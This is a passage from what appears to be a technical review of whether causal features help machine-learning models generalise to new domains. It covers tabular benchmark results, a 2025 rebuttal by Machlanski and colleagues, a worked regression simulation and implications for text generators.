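Models with all the features had the highest accuracy, up to the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in the new one. Causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains either. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the features. Models with causal features had a smaller drop only in the task of predicting death in hospital, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome.

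Models with causal features did essentially the same in seven of the 16 tasks. That is unsurprising for predicting death in hospital, where the five causal features are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. In such tasks, the comparison shows that the causal features are weak predictors, but it shows little about whether their relationship with the outcome is stable.

The size of the advantage varied widely. For income, accuracy in the new domain ranged from about 60% for a constant guess to just over 80% with all the features. For diabetes, all the feature sets and the constant guess scored around 83%, within little more than one percentage point of each other. Reddy and colleagues report that a neural network's accuracy on the same two tasks fell from 82.9% to 81.5% for income and from 87.7% to 83.2% for diabetes.

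They also compared the three feature sets on eight of the tasks. Each cell below gives average accuracy in the training domains, then in the new domain.

| Model | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2 → 69.9 | 84.8 → 76.7 | 85.2 → 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 → 69.7 | 81.9 → 73.8 | 83.6 → 73.3 |

The strict causal set clearly performs worst. The wider set nearly matches the full feature set, and is slightly better for the neural network in the new domain. These averages come from five random settings per model, without tuning, so a difference of half a point means little. The wider set also contains most of the features in many tasks, so similar results are likely.

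Nastl and Hardt checked whether mistakes in sorting the features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the wider set, and tried 500 random subsets in each of 14 tasks. The only exceptions came from the online lessons, where leaving out the skill a question tests improved accuracy at new schools, although that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

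### Methods that look for the causes themselves

Eight tasks had enough training domains for methods that learn invariant relationships from data. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for example, seeks a representation for which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain. None of these five methods beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Tuning may have worsened their results, because choosing settings by accuracy in the training domains favours a weak invariance penalty.

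Causal discovery algorithms, which infer causes from statistical patterns, rarely found any. The PC algorithm found causes in 4 of 14 tasks, and a related algorithm that allows for hidden variables found them in one. Both outputs listed high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, but Nastl and Hardt consider the opposite direction the plausible one.

A third algorithm, invariant causal prediction, searches for sets of features whose relationship with the outcome is the same in every training domain. In four of the six tasks where it could run, it found no such set. With large samples (about 121,000 people for income), even a tiny difference between domains can cause a set to fail the statistical test, so the relationships may have changed only slightly. Still, the result suggests that the exact invariance assumed by the theory did not hold even among the training domains.

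### The reply of 2025

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the income, public health coverage and voting tasks, where causal features had done especially badly. They used Nastl and Hardt's plots of concept shift, the change between domains in how the outcome depends on a feature. Several features in the causal set, including place of birth and race in the income task, had some of the largest shifts, while many non-causal features hardly shifted.

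Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were sorted incorrectly or there were unmeasured confounders, and that models with all the features did better because they could use stable non-causal ones. On this reading, the study shows that these data violate the theory's assumptions, not that the theory is false.

Nastl and Hardt had already drawn that conclusion. They point out that the theory requires all the causes to be in the data and the mechanism behind the outcome to stay fixed, and they doubt that ordinary tables meet these conditions. Causal effects can also differ between places. For example, smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

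The main disagreement is about what to do next. Nastl and Hardt want advocates of causal methods to produce real datasets on which these methods perform better. Machlanski and colleagues object that the study did not check whether features were stable before including them. With that check, however, the study would test whether stable features transfer instead of whether causes do. Checking stability in the new domain would also require labels from that domain.

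The plots are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show shifts one feature at a time, while the theory predicts stability only when a model conditions on all the causes together. Even if income depends on age and education by a fixed rule, its relationship with age alone will differ between a region where older people are well educated and one where they are not.

### How large must the shift be?

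Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data from the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, and the noise has a variance of 1. In training, s was 1. When s was still 1 in the test data, linear regression on all the features predicted better. When s became −1, regression on x alone did.

The break-even point lies between these two cases. Suppose r is unrelated to x and b·r has variance 1. With unlimited training data, the mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)² with all features and 1 + s² with x alone.

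| s in the new domain | All features | x alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.00 | 2.00 |

The correlation must therefore lose more than half its strength before dropping r helps. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features also did best only after a strong shift.

The equation does not fit the labels well, though. Since r helps generate y, it would normally count as a cause, and changing s alters the mechanism that the theory assumes is fixed. The simulation shows that dropping an unstable feature can help, whether or not it is a cause.

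### Explanations since then

Nastl and Hardt do not seem to have answered the reply, but other researchers have tried to explain their result. Reddy and colleagues attribute it to a shift in hidden confounders, such as state welfare policies, and estimate that the relationship between features and outcome shifted in all eight of their datasets. These estimates are hard to trust because seven of them are close to 2, while information about a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 1 bit.

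Nastl and Hardt suggest a simpler explanation. They argue that if every domain is a reweighting of the others, with no case given zero weight, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features or if the features determine the outcome, but not in general. For example, the reversed collection of reviews is a reweighting of the training reviews by sentiment and mention of food, yet the best guess for a positive review changes from "mentions food" to "does not mention food".

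*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo et al., 2025) distinguishes necessary from sufficient conditions for generalisation. To be optimal in every domain, a model must be optimal in all the training domains, and its representation must keep all the information that the input contains about the causal factors. Success is guaranteed if, for example, the model is optimal in the training domains and its representation depends only on the causal factors. With few training domains, nobody can verify that the representation depends only on those factors. Methods that push towards this may also discard causal information, which violates a necessary condition.

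This could explain why IRM and similar methods did poorly on the tables. A strict causal set that omits real causes similarly loses information. Vuong and colleagues also argue that combining several models, or averaging their weights, helps preserve the necessary information. This fits the tests by Yu and colleagues, in which weight averaging did well. But Vuong and colleagues assume that the outcome depends on the causal factors in the same way everywhere, which is in doubt for the tables.

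The latest theory gives causal knowledge a more limited role. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression with plenty of data from the old domain and a few labelled examples from the new one. Causal knowledge supplies a list of candidate models, such as one that predicts skin cancer from its causes and another that adds a symptom, and the labelled examples help to choose between them. No algorithm can reliably exploit the list unless the candidates' errors in the new domain differ by more than roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the number of labelled examples. Large shifts tend to produce such differences.

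### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

The tabular tasks may also be poorly suited to showing a benefit. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks contain no shift in spurious correlations that would harm an ordinary model. Such benchmarks cannot show the benefit of removing those correlations.

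Averages can hide the harm as well. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent subsets of the test data in widely used benchmarks where models with higher accuracy on familiar data were no longer more accurate on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data and irrelevant features can even make this relationship negative. An average over all of New England could therefore hide groups for whom a model with fewer features would do better, although nobody has shown this for the 16 tasks.

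### From tables to text generators

The tabular study does not test the backdoor formula, because choosing input features is different from averaging over a confounder. A model with only causal features never receives the others, whereas an adjusted review generator still receives the full request and only changes how it weights the categories. CI-Seq2Seq is the generator closest to feature selection, because it separates core content from side content. But an article has no labelled columns for experts to sort, so the network has to learn the separation, as IRM does.

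The harm from discarding information carries over to text generation. Both approaches discard something that predicts the output in the training data, and in the tabular tasks that information usually remained useful after the shift. The planted tests reversed one known correlation, but real shifts in text, such as a move from one news source to another, also tend to change many things moderately. The benefit of anti-causal features carries over less well, because a summary or a description of a table normally doesn't influence its input.

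Causal features have done better in some tests outside tabular data. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports gains on five real-world datasets from removing non-causal directions from a model's representation of each test case. Finding these directions requires knowing in advance which changes to an input leave its causal features intact. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) tests ways to predict whether a language model will answer correctly. Under distribution shift, a method based on internal variables that cause the model's answer was the best in 8 of 10 tests. Researchers can check what a network's internal variables cause by intervening on them, but they cannot intervene on the causes of diabetes in a survey.

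Nastl and Hardt also describe a case in which causal modelling should help. Hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where aggressive treatment reduced their risk of death below that of other patients. A model trained on these records could rate patients with asthma as safe to treat at home, but sending them home without that treatment would break the correlation between asthma and lower risk. A request for a positive review breaks a correlation in the same way, so the case for adjustment is stronger in controlled generation than in summarisation.
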